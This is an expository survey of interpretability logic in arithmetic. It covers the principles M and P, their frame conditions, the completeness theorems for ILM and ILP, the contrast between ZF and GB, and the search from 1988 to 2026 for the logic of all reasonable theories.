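P: A ▷ B → □(A ▷ B)

M holds in Peano arithmetic because full induction lets PA define a map that sends every original number to an interpreted number. Suppose k interprets PA + B in PA + A, and work in a model of PA + A + □C. Some number p in it codes a proof of C. Coding a proof of C is a checkable condition, and the map preserves it, so the interpreted model satisfies □C as well as B. The argument works for any Σ1 sentence in place of □C, and de Jongh and Veltman credit Montagna with this general form. According to Joosten and Visser, Vítězslav Švejdar and Per Lindström also knew independently that M is valid in PA.

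P holds when T has finitely many axioms. Let D be their conjunction. A translation k then interprets T + B in T + A if there is a single proof in T that A implies the k-translation of D ∧ B. So A ▷ B is equivalent to the statement that such a translation and proof exist, which is Σ1. T proves that if they exist, then T proves that they exist, and this is P. Over PA, an interpretation needs infinitely many proofs, one for each axiom, and there may be no single number that codes them all.

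Each principle corresponds to a condition on frames:

| Principle | Condition on frames | Theories in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| M | if u S_w v and v R z, then u R z | theories with full induction |
| P | if w R y, y R u and u S_w v, then u S_y v | finitely axiomatised theories |

For M, suppose A ▷ B is true at w, and A ∧ □C is true at a world u accessible from w. Then u has an S_w-arrow to some world v where B is true. By the condition, every successor of v is also a successor of u, so C is true at every successor of v, and □C is true at v. For P, suppose A ▷ B is true at w and y is accessible from w. If A is true at a world u accessible from y, then u has an S_w-arrow to some v where B is true, and by the condition this is also an S_y-arrow. So A ▷ B is true at y.

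Neither M nor P implies the other. To get a model of P in which M fails, let w see u, v and z, let v also see z, and let u S_w v and u S_w z hold. If A is true only at u and B only at v, then w satisfies A ▷ B but not (A ∧ □⊥) ▷ (B ∧ □⊥), since u has no successors but v has one. To get a model of M in which P fails, let w see y, u and v, let y also see u, and let u S_w v and y S_w v hold. With A and B as before, A ▷ B is true at w but false at y, because u S_y v does not hold.

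The three-world model violates both conditions, and both logics prove the formula it refutes. In ILM, applying M to ⊤ ▷ ◇⊤ with ⊥ for C gives □⊥ ▷ (◇⊤ ∧ □⊥). The right side is a contradiction, so T proves ¬□⊥. Löb's axiom then gives □⊥, meaning that T is inconsistent. In ILP, P gives □(⊤ ▷ ◇⊤), and applying J4 inside the box gives □(◇⊤ → ◇◇⊤), which is equivalent to □(□□⊥ → □⊥). Löb's axiom then gives □□⊥. Applying J4 to the original assumption gives □□⊥ → □⊥, so □⊥ follows.

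The modal completeness proof for ILP is close to the one for IL. De Jongh and Veltman found that a single relation S, restricted to the worlds accessible from w, can replace all the S_w. The proof for ILM is harder because each use of M adds new formulas to the finite set Φ, and those produce further formulas. They had to show that this process yields only finitely many formulas up to provable equivalence. Validity in IL and ILP depends only on models in which R forms a tree. But unfolding an ILM-model into a tree can destroy the condition for M, and some formulas are true in all ILM-models on trees but not provable in ILM.

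### The arithmetical completeness theorems

An arithmetical translation of a modal formula replaces its letters with sentences of T, □ with provability in T, and ▷ with interpretability over T. Visser conjectured that ILM axiomatises the formulas whose translations are all provable in PA. Volodya Shavrukov proved this in 1988, and Berarducci proved it independently in a paper published in 1990. Visser proved the corresponding theorem for ILP, a result that de Jongh and Veltman credit to him and Craig Smoryński.

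Both theorems assume that T is sequential, meaning that it can code finite sequences of all its objects, and that it contains a modest amount of arithmetic. T must also be Σ1-sound, which means that it proves no false Σ1 sentence. PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent shows why soundness matters. This theory is consistent and has full induction, but it proves its own inconsistency, □⊥, which is not a theorem of ILM. With these assumptions the theorems are:

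- If T has full induction for all formulas of its language, then ILM proves A if and only if T proves every translation of A.
- If T has finitely many axioms and proves that superexponentiation is total, then ILP proves A if and only if T proves every translation of A.

Superexponentiation sends x to a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. Joosten and Visser remark that the class of theories with logic ILM is somewhat larger than the theorem above states, and Bílková et al. (2009) describe ILM as the logic of essentially reflexive theories. The condition on superexponentiation cannot simply be dropped, because ILP is not complete for the theory with Σ1-collection, the totality of ordinary exponentiation, and induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. P is valid in that theory, so the theory's logic must contain principles beyond ILP.

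GL, by contrast, is the provability logic of every Σ1-sound theory with enough arithmetic to prove that exponentiation is total. ILM and ILP both prove exactly the same formulas without ▷ as GL does, so they differ only in formulas that contain ▷.

### From a finite model to arithmetic

Both completeness proofs follow Solovay's method of simulating a finite model by sentences. If ILM does not prove a formula A, then A is false at some world of a finite ILM-model. We add a new root from which every other world is accessible, and use the diagonal lemma to define a computable walk through the worlds. The walk starts at the root and moves from its current world i to a world j with i R j when we find a proof in PA that the walk does not end at j.

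Let λ_j be the sentence "the walk ends at j". The walk never actually leaves the root, but PA cannot prove this, since every λ_j is consistent with PA. The translation of each letter p is the disjunction of the λ_j for the worlds j where p is true. The aim is to show that PA + λ_j proves the translation of each relevant formula true at j and refutes the translation of each one false at j. Then PA cannot prove the translation of A, because PA + λ_j is consistent and refutes that translation when j is a world where A is false.

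Solovay's walk moves only along R, which is enough for □. For ▷, λ_u must interpret λ_v whenever u S_w v. By the Orey–Hájek characterisation, this holds if PA + λ_u proves, for each n, that the first n axioms of PA do not refute λ_v. One version of the construction ensures this by letting the walk move along S as well. It may move from u to v when a finite part of PA is found to refute λ_v, provided this part is smaller than any yet found to refute λ_u. The sizes decrease with each such move, so the walk still ends.

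For any fixed n, we can argue in PA + λ_u as follows. Since PA is essentially reflexive and λ_u is true, the first n axioms do not refute λ_u. If they refuted λ_v, the walk would eventually reach that refutation and leave u, but by λ_u it ends at u. So they do not refute λ_v either.

The construction must also prevent unwanted interpretations. If B ▷ C is false at w, then B is true at some world u accessible from w, and C is false at every world that S_w reaches from u. "The walk has visited u" is a Σ1 sentence, so by the general form of M, an interpretation of PA + C in PA + B (where B and C stand for their translations) would preserve it. From u the walk can move only to worlds that S_w reaches from u, where C is false. The interpreted theory would therefore be inconsistent, although the interpreting theory is consistent with λ_u.

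For finitely axiomatised theories, a theorem of Harvey Friedman takes the place of the Orey–Hájek characterisation. It uses elementary arithmetic (EA), which has induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers and proves that exponentiation is total. It also uses cut-free proofs, which are proofs without detours and are unrelated to definable cuts. If T is sequential and finitely axiomatised, then T + A interprets T + B if and only if EA proves that, if no cut-free proof derives a contradiction from T + A, then none derives one from T + B.

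In one direction, an interpretation turns a detour-free refutation of T + B into a refutation of T + A. The new refutation may contain detours, but their complexity has a fixed bound, so EA can remove them with a fixed number of exponentiations. In the other direction, T + A can define truth for formulas of the complexity of its own axioms. It may lack the induction to show that all its detour-free proofs preserve truth, but it can show this for proofs whose codes lie in a suitable definable cut. The implication proved in EA then gives the consistency of T + B on a smaller cut, where T + A can carry out the Henkin construction.

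Friedman's characterisation turns A ▷ B into a statement about what EA proves, so the sentences that simulate a finite ILP-model must have the right properties for provability in EA as well as in T. T needs superexponentiation to prove that every proof has a detour-free version, and hence that the two notions of consistency agree.

### ZF and Gödel–Bernays set theory

ZF has full induction for the natural numbers, so its logic is ILM. GB has finitely many axioms and proves that superexponentiation is total, so its logic is ILP. A single sentence is enough to separate their interpretations.

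Assume that ZF is consistent, and let ρ be its Rosser sentence, "for every proof of ρ in ZF there is a smaller proof of ¬ρ". By Rosser's theorem, ZF proves neither ρ nor ¬ρ. Since ρ is a Π1 sentence, ZF could interpret ZF + ρ only if it proved ρ, so ZF does not interpret ZF + ρ.

ZF does not interpret ZF + ¬ρ either. Let σ be the sentence that there is a proof of ¬ρ with no smaller proof of ρ. Since ¬ρ is equivalent to there being a proof of ρ with no smaller proof of ¬ρ, ZF + ¬ρ proves ¬σ. If ZF interpreted ZF + ¬ρ, it would also prove ¬σ, which is a Π1 sentence. Now suppose ZF were inconsistent. Both ρ and ¬ρ would have proofs, and ¬ρ would be true if the smallest of these proved ρ, while σ would be true if it proved ¬ρ. So ρ and ¬σ together imply that ZF is consistent. Rosser's argument includes the converse, that the consistency of ZF implies ρ, so ZF would prove that ρ is equivalent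 to its consistency. ZF + ρ would then prove its own consistency by the formalised version of Rosser's theorem, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

GB interprets both GB + ρ and GB + ¬ρ. For a sentence φ about sets, EA proves that GB + φ has no detour-free refutation if and only if ZF + φ is consistent. EA also proves Rosser's theorem in the form "if ZF is consistent, then so are ZF + ρ and ZF + ¬ρ". The two interpretations then follow by Friedman's characterisation. The Σ1 form of M fails in GB because of these interpretations. If it held, an interpretation of GB + ρ in GB would preserve the Σ1 sentence ¬ρ, so GB + ¬ρ would interpret a contradiction and GB would prove ρ.

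So ρ is an Orey sentence of GB but not of ZF. ZF has other Orey sentences, and de Jongh and Veltman showed that none of their logics excludes them. In one model, a world has two successors that have no successors of their own, p is true at just one of the two, and S relates each to the other. Then p ▷ ¬p and ¬p ▷ p are both true at the first world, and the frame satisfies the conditions for M and P.

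Hájek's sentence from the early 1970s is interpretable over ZF but not over GB, and the reverse is true of ρ. So although ZF and GB prove the same theorems about sets, neither theory's interpretability relation includes the other's.

### Later results on the three logics

The finite model property shows that IL is decidable, but not how much computation deciding it takes. Mikec, Pakhomov and Vuković (2018), in *Complexity of the interpretability logic IL*, proved that deciding whether a formula is a theorem of IL is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can do it with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that the problem is as hard as any other with such an algorithm. Félix Bou and Joosten had already proved PSPACE-hardness, even for formulas without propositional letters.

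The algorithm of Mikec and colleagues searches for a model without ever storing all of it. To make A ▷ B false at a world, it guesses which relevant formulas must be false at every world that S reaches from the counterexample, and which must be true at some such world. It then checks separately that each required world can exist. Each step down into the model adds a new formula of the form C ▷ ⊥ to those that must be true. There are only linearly many such formulas, so the recursion has linear depth, and the algorithm can reuse its memory between branches.

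Horvat, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Uniform interpolation for interpretability logic*, strengthened the interpolation theorem of Areces, Hoogland and de Jongh. In ordinary Craig interpolation, the formula between A and B may depend on both, whereas uniform interpolation requires a formula I that depends only on A and a set V of letters. This formula must contain only letters from V, IL must prove A → I, and IL must prove I → B whenever B contains only letters from V and IL proves A → B. The formula I is therefore the strongest consequence of A that can be expressed with the letters in V.

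Horvat and colleagues construct the interpolant I from a systematic proof search, which can return to an earlier stage. Each such loop introduces a new letter and an equation for it. The letter occurs only inside modal operators, so they can use de Jongh and Visser's fixed-point theorem to solve the equation and eliminate the letter. The result carries over to ILP through a translation that replaces every A ▷ B by (A ▷ B) ∧ □(A ▷ B). ILP proves each formula equivalent to its translation, and IL proves the translation of every theorem of ILP. Attempts to prove uniform interpolation for IL using models have so far failed.

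In *Provability Models* (2025), Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda replaced the relations S_w in models for ILM with propositional theories, attaching a theory T_u to each accessible world u. The formula □A is true at w if T_u proves A for every u accessible from w. A ▷ B is true at w if, for every such u and every formula E, whenever T_u proves B → ◇E it also proves A → ◇E. Since a consistency statement is Π1, this is a modal version of Π1-conservativity, which the Orey–Hájek theorem equates with interpretability over PA. The theories must be closed under the step from A to □A and satisfy a condition that links them to the truths at neighbouring worlds. They proved that ILM is sound for such models when R has no infinite chains, and complete for those whose worlds form a finite tree, whereas Veltman models for ILM cannot in general be trees.

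## The search for the principles common to all theories, 1988 to 2026

Many theories have neither full induction nor a finite axiomatisation, so their logic need not be ILM or ILP. Logicians therefore also study IL(All), the set of modal formulas A such that every reasonable arithmetical theory T proves every translation of A. Since 1988 they have proposed several axiomatisations of IL(All), but newly discovered principles have shown one after another to be incomplete.

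### What counts as a reasonable theory

Joosten and Visser place two definite requirements on T. First, it must contain enough arithmetic to verify the basic principles. They suggest induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, Σ1-collection, and the totality of the function 2^((log x)²), which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than exponentiation. Second, T must be sequential, meaning that it can code finite sequences of its own objects.

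Beyond this, they deliberately leave the class open. If it turned out that only the theories that prove exponentiation total share an elegant logic, they would call those theories the reasonable ones. The 2020 survey by Joosten and colleagues requires exponentiation, while other papers start from Samuel Buss's weak theory S¹₂, which is closely tied to polynomial-time computation.

IL(All) contains IL, because J1–J5 hold in all these theories. It lies inside both ILM and ILP, because a principle common to all theories must hold in PA and in Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB). But it is smaller than the intersection of ILM and ILP. Consider the formula

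A ▷ ◇B → □(A ▷ ◇B).

ILP proves A ▷ ◇B → □(A ▷ ◇B) because the formula is an instance of P. ILM proves it too. Applying M to A ▷ ◇B, with ¬B for C, gives (A ∧ □¬B) ▷ (◇B ∧ □¬B). The right side is a contradiction, so □(A → ◇B) follows, and then □(A ▷ ◇B) by J1. Visser nevertheless showed in the 1990s that the formula fails in some reasonable theory. His proof depends on a difficult theorem of Shavrukov's, and Joosten and Visser asked for a more direct proof.

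Maarten de Rijke solved one fragment of the problem by finding the logic of all theories for formulas in which ▷ occurs only in the form ⊤ ▷ A.

### W and the first conjecture

The first principle beyond IL that logicians found to hold in every reasonable theory was

W: A ▷ B → A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A).

In 1988 Visser conjectured that ILW, which is IL plus W, is IL(All). W strengthens the IL theorem A ▷ A ∧ □¬A, which adds □¬A only when T + A interprets itself. ILW also proves (⊤ ▷ ◇⊤) → □⊥, the formula that fails in the three-world model:

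1. ⊤ ▷ ◇⊤ implies ⊤ ▷ (◇⊤ ∧ □⊥), by W, since □¬⊤ is □⊥.
2. ◇⊤ ∧ □⊥ is a contradiction, so ⊤ ▷ ⊥.
3. By J4, ◇⊤ implies ◇⊥, which is false, so □⊥.

The same argument with A in place of ⊤ gives A ▷ ◇A → □¬A.

### Definable cuts and Pudlák's theorem

A proof that W holds in every theory cannot assume that the theory has full induction or finitely many axioms. Definable cuts substitute for the missing induction.

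Suppose T proves J(0) and proves that J(x) implies J(x + 1), but lacks the induction to conclude that J holds of every number. Solovay showed how to shorten any such J to a definable cut closed under addition, multiplication and the function 2^((log x)²). We can think of the numbers in the cut as small.

What GB can prove about consistency depends on which numbers may code proofs. GB neither proves nor refutes the consistency of ZF for its usual numbers, but it does prove that no number in a certain cut codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

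The formula □^J C means "some number in J codes a proof of C", and ◇^J C means ¬□^J ¬C. The proofs below use three facts about cuts.

- **□C → □□^J C.** T proves of each particular number n that n is in J, however large n is. Since J is closed under doubling and adding one, T can get from 0 to n in about log n steps, and even a weak theory can show that this short proof exists. So if p codes a proof of C, T proves both that p codes such a proof and that p is in J.
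- **◇^J A ▷ A.** The Henkin construction needs only the numbers in a cut, so it is enough that no small number codes a refutation of A.
- **Pudlák's theorem.** If k interprets T + B in T + A, then there is a cut J that T + A can map isomorphically onto an initial segment of the interpreted numbers.

By Pudlák's theorem, a proof of C coded in J has a counterpart among the interpreted numbers. Therefore

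(A ∧ □^J C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

This is a weakened form of M. The modal language cannot express it directly because the cut J depends on the interpretation k. The weakened form yields a modal principle only where something else guarantees that a proof of C has a small code.

The proof of W adapts the derivation of A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A). Suppose A ▷ B, and let J be the cut from Pudlák's theorem. The derivation still works when □ is restricted to proofs in J, so A ▷ (A ∧ □^J ¬A). By Pudlák's theorem, (A ∧ □^J ¬A) ▷ (B ∧ □¬A). By J2, these two facts give A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A).

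### M0, W* and P0

The second principle to emerge was

M0: A ▷ B → (◇A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

It differs from M in having ◇A where M has A. To prove it, again suppose A ▷ B and let J be the cut. If □C holds, then □□^J C holds by the first fact about cuts. Together with ◇A this gives ◇(A ∧ □^J C). Hence

◇A ∧ □C ▷ ◇(A ∧ □^J C) ▷ A ∧ □^J C ▷ B ∧ □C,

by J1, J5 and Pudlák's theorem in turn.

ILW does not prove M0, so the first conjecture was false. In 1991 Visser replaced it with the conjecture that IL(All) is ILW*, where

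W*: A ▷ B → (B ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C ∧ □¬A).

De Jongh showed that, over IL, W* is equivalent to W and M0 together.

The next principle came from the models. In the autumn of 1998 work on a modal completeness proof for ILM0 had stalled, and it seemed that a stronger logic might be easier to handle. A Veltman frame validates M0 if it satisfies this condition:

if w R y, y R u, u S_w v and v R z, then y R z.

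Visser changed the conclusion from y R z to u S_y z. This is a stronger demand, because S_y relates only worlds accessible from y. The corresponding formula is

P0: A ▷ ◇B → □(A ▷ B).

Joosten and Visser call it a real surprise that a principle with purely modal origins holds in every reasonable theory. The arithmetical proof is short. Suppose k interprets T + ◇B in T + A, and let T₀ be a suitably large finite part of T. A single proof shows that k interprets T₀ + ◇B in T + A, so this is a Σ1 fact, and T proves it. The Henkin construction requires very little arithmetic, so T also proves that T₀ + ◇B interprets T + B. Composing the two interpretations gives □(A ▷ B). The argument does not give □(A ▷ ◇B), the conclusion of the formula that fails in some theories, because it only shows that T proves that T + A interprets T₀ + ◇B, not T + ◇B.

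P0 does not follow from W*, so the second conjecture was also false. In 2000, Joosten and Visser conjectured that adding P0 to ILW* gives IL(All), although Joosten had conjectured the opposite in his 1998 master's thesis.

They also recommended frames as a guide to further principles. Anything in IL(All) must be valid on the frames for ILM and on those for ILP, so one can look for conditions that both kinds of frame satisfy. This produces candidates, but some may fail in arithmetic. In the situation w R y, y R u, u S_w v and v R z, a frame for ILM has y R u R z, and a frame for ILP has y R v R z. In both there is a world between y and z, which suggests the principle

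A ▷ B → (◇A ∧ □□C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

It is stronger than M0, and Joosten and Visser conjectured that it does not hold in every reasonable theory.

### The principle R

The conjecture of 2000 lasted about a decade. Goris and Joosten (2011), in *A New Principle in the Interpretability Logic of all Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, refuted it with

R: A ▷ B → ¬(A ▷ ¬C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

They found R while trying to formulate a condition under which ILW*P0 would be modally complete. R implies M0, because ◇A ∧ □C implies ¬(A ▷ ¬C) by J4. R also implies P0. Substituting ◇B for B and ¬B for C in R turns its right side into the contradiction ◇B ∧ □¬B, so A ▷ ◇B implies □(A ▷ B).

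The soundness proof uses cuts once more. Suppose A ▷ B, with cut J. The main step is to show that

¬(A ▷ ¬C) → ◇(A ∧ □^J C).

If the right side is false, then T proves that A implies ◇^J ¬C. So A ▷ ◇^J ¬C, and since ◇^J ¬C ▷ ¬C, A ▷ ¬C. This makes the left side false as well. The proof then continues from ◇(A ∧ □^J C) as for M0.

The natural next conjecture was that IL(All) is ILRW, the logic obtained by adding the principles R and W to IL. After so many refutations, Goris and Joosten were "rather hesitant" to propose it and said they had strong evidence against it.

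### Models in which S_w leads to sets

R and P0 have the same condition on Veltman frames, so every frame that validates P0 also validates R and M0. But ILP0, the logic IL plus P0, proves neither R nor M0, so it is incomplete for ordinary Veltman models.

Generalised Veltman semantics can distinguish these principles. Rineke Verbrugge first presented it in unpublished work of 1992, though Mikec and Vuković's *Interpretability logics and generalized Veltman semantics* (2019) credits de Jongh with the definition. In a generalised model, S_w relates a world u to non-empty sets V of worlds accessible from w. A ▷ B is true at w if, for every world u accessible from w where A is true, there is some V such that u S_w V and B is true at every world in V. The condition that replaces transitivity is that if u S_w V, and v S_w Z_v for each v in V, then S_w relates u to the union of the sets Z_v.

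Goris and Joosten separate M0 from P0 with a frame of seven worlds:

- w R y and y R u;
- u S_w {v₁, v₂};
- v₁ R z₁ and v₂ R z₂;
- u S_y {z₁}, and so y R z₁, but not y R z₂.

We also add the relations that the general conditions on frames require. In an ordinary frame for P0, an arrow from u to v₂ would force u S_y z₂ and therefore y R z₂. In the generalised frame, P0 requires only that S_y lead from u to some non-empty subset of {z₁, z₂}, so {z₁} is enough.

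M0 fails at w. Let A be true only at u, B only at v₁ and v₂, and C only at the worlds accessible from y. Then A ▷ B is true at w, and ◇A ∧ □C is true at y. The only set of B-worlds that S_w reaches from y is {v₁, v₂}, and □C is false at v₂ because C is false at z₂.

Every generalised model can be converted into an ordinary model that satisfies the same formulas, but the new model may violate the logic's frame condition. Mikec and Vuković proved that ILP0 is complete for its generalised models, so no conversion can always preserve frame conditions.

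Using sets also simplifies completeness proofs. In an ordinary model for ILM0, a single world at the end of an S_w-arrow may have to satisfy conditions imposed by several other worlds at once. In a generalised model, each of those other worlds can have its own subset of V.

Sets also make filtration possible, which merges worlds satisfying the same relevant formulas to obtain a finite model. Logicians know how to do this for generalised models but not for ordinary ones. The table shows what was known about ordinary models when Mikec and Vuković wrote.

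| Logic | Complete for ordinary models? | Do finite ordinary models suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| ILW | yes | yes |
| ILM0 | yes | unknown |
| ILW* | yes | unknown |
| ILP0 | no | no, since the logic is incomplete |
| ILR | unknown | unknown |

For generalised models the answer is yes for all five logics, so they are all decidable. The results for ILP0 and ILR were new in 2019.

### Two infinite series

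In *Two series of formalized interpretability principles for weak systems of arithmetic* (preprint 2015, journal version 2020), Goris and Joosten confirmed that the list of common principles must include more than R and W. Both series start with R, and all their principles hold in every theory that extends S¹₂.

In the first series, the "slim hierarchy", each principle implies the one before it. The principle after R is

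A ▷ B → (¬(A ▷ ¬C) ∧ (E ▷ ◇D)) ▷ (B ∧ □C ∧ (E ▷ D)).

It lets the interpreting theory pass on information about a second interpretation in weakened form, since E ▷ ◇D on the left becomes E ▷ D on the right. Later members nest further interpretations inside these.

The principles of the second, "broad" series do not form a hierarchy, and no two of them give the same logic when added to IL. The first one after R is

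A ▷ B → (◇¬(D ▷ ¬C) ∧ (D ▷ A)) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

Its proof requires a sharper form of Pudlák's theorem: if D ▷ A, then for every cut J there is a cut K such that (D ∧ □^K C) ▷ (A ∧ □^J C). So a proof of C with a sufficiently small code remains small after the interpretation. As in the proof for R, ◇¬(D ▷ ¬C) gives ◇(D ∧ □^K C) for every cut K. Let J be the cut for A ▷ B. Then ◇(A ∧ □^J C) follows by the sharper theorem and J4, and J5 and Pudlák's theorem complete the proof. Later principles in the series use longer chains of interpretations.

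Goris and Joosten expected that the two series could be combined into further principles. Joosten also proposed a conjecture that does not depend on a list of principles. It uses the conditions of the form "if x, y and z are related in such and such a way, then y S_x z" that hold in all ILM frames and all ILP frames. He conjectured that IL(All) is the set of formulas valid on all frames that satisfy every one of these conditions. This would characterise IL(All) by its models, but axioms would still have to be found.

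### Soundness without cuts

Until recently, the only soundness proofs for the two series used cuts. These proofs start from the argument for M and weaken it. In *Feferman Interpretability* (2024), Joosten, Mikec and Visser start from P instead. Their system FIL, which develops earlier work by Joosten and Visser, adapts Feferman's method of redefining a theory's axiom set.

P holds for finitely axiomatised theories because A ▷ B is then a Σ1 sentence. To imitate this for any T, suppose k interprets T + B in T + A, and let T^[k] be the theory whose axioms are the axioms φ of T for which T + A proves the translation φ^k. Each axiom also includes the code of such a proof, so a fast algorithm can recognise the axioms. Since k is an interpretation, T^[k] has the same theorems as T. T may be unable to prove this, but it can prove that k interprets T^[k] in T + A, because this holds by definition.

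FIL has labelled operators □^k, ◇^k and ▷^k, in which T^[k] replaces T as the theory that does the proving or that T + A interprets. From A ▷ B we may infer □(A ▷^k B), which is a labelled version of P. M0 then follows in six steps:

1. □(A ▷^k B), from A ▷ B.
2. □(◇A → ◇^k B), by J4.
3. □(◇A ∧ □C → ◇^k(B ∧ □C)), because □C is Σ1 and T^[k] proves it if it is true.
4. ◇A ∧ □C ▷ ◇^k(B ∧ □C), by J1.
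5. ◇A ∧ □C ▷^k B ∧ □C, by J5.
6. ◇A ∧ □C ▷ B ∧ □C, because T^[k] and T have the same theorems.

The last step is valid only outside the box, where we can still use the assumption that k is an interpretation. Without the labels, the derivation is an ordinary proof of M0 in ILP. Joosten, Mikec and Visser treat W, R and both infinite series the same way. Their method also covers more theories, because it does not require T to be sequential. T only has to interpret S¹₂ and have an axiom set that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise.

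### Primitive recursive arithmetic and the open problem

Little is known about the logics of individual theories outside the two classes that ILM and ILP cover. The best-known case is primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). The argument for P does not apply to it because it has no finite axiomatisation, and the completeness theorem for ILM does not apply because it is reflexive but not essentially reflexive. PRA's logic contains IL(All) by definition, and Bílková, de Jongh and Joosten, and later Thomas Icard and Joosten, obtained partial results about what else it contains. Marianne Kalsbeek described the logic of elementary arithmetic by a class of models, but nobody has found axioms for it.

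In a 2020 survey, Joosten and colleagues suggested that a natural description of IL(All) may need a richer language than □ and ▷, given how many principles had emerged. In June 2024, Joosten and colleagues still listed IL(All) and the interpretability logic of PRA as open problems.
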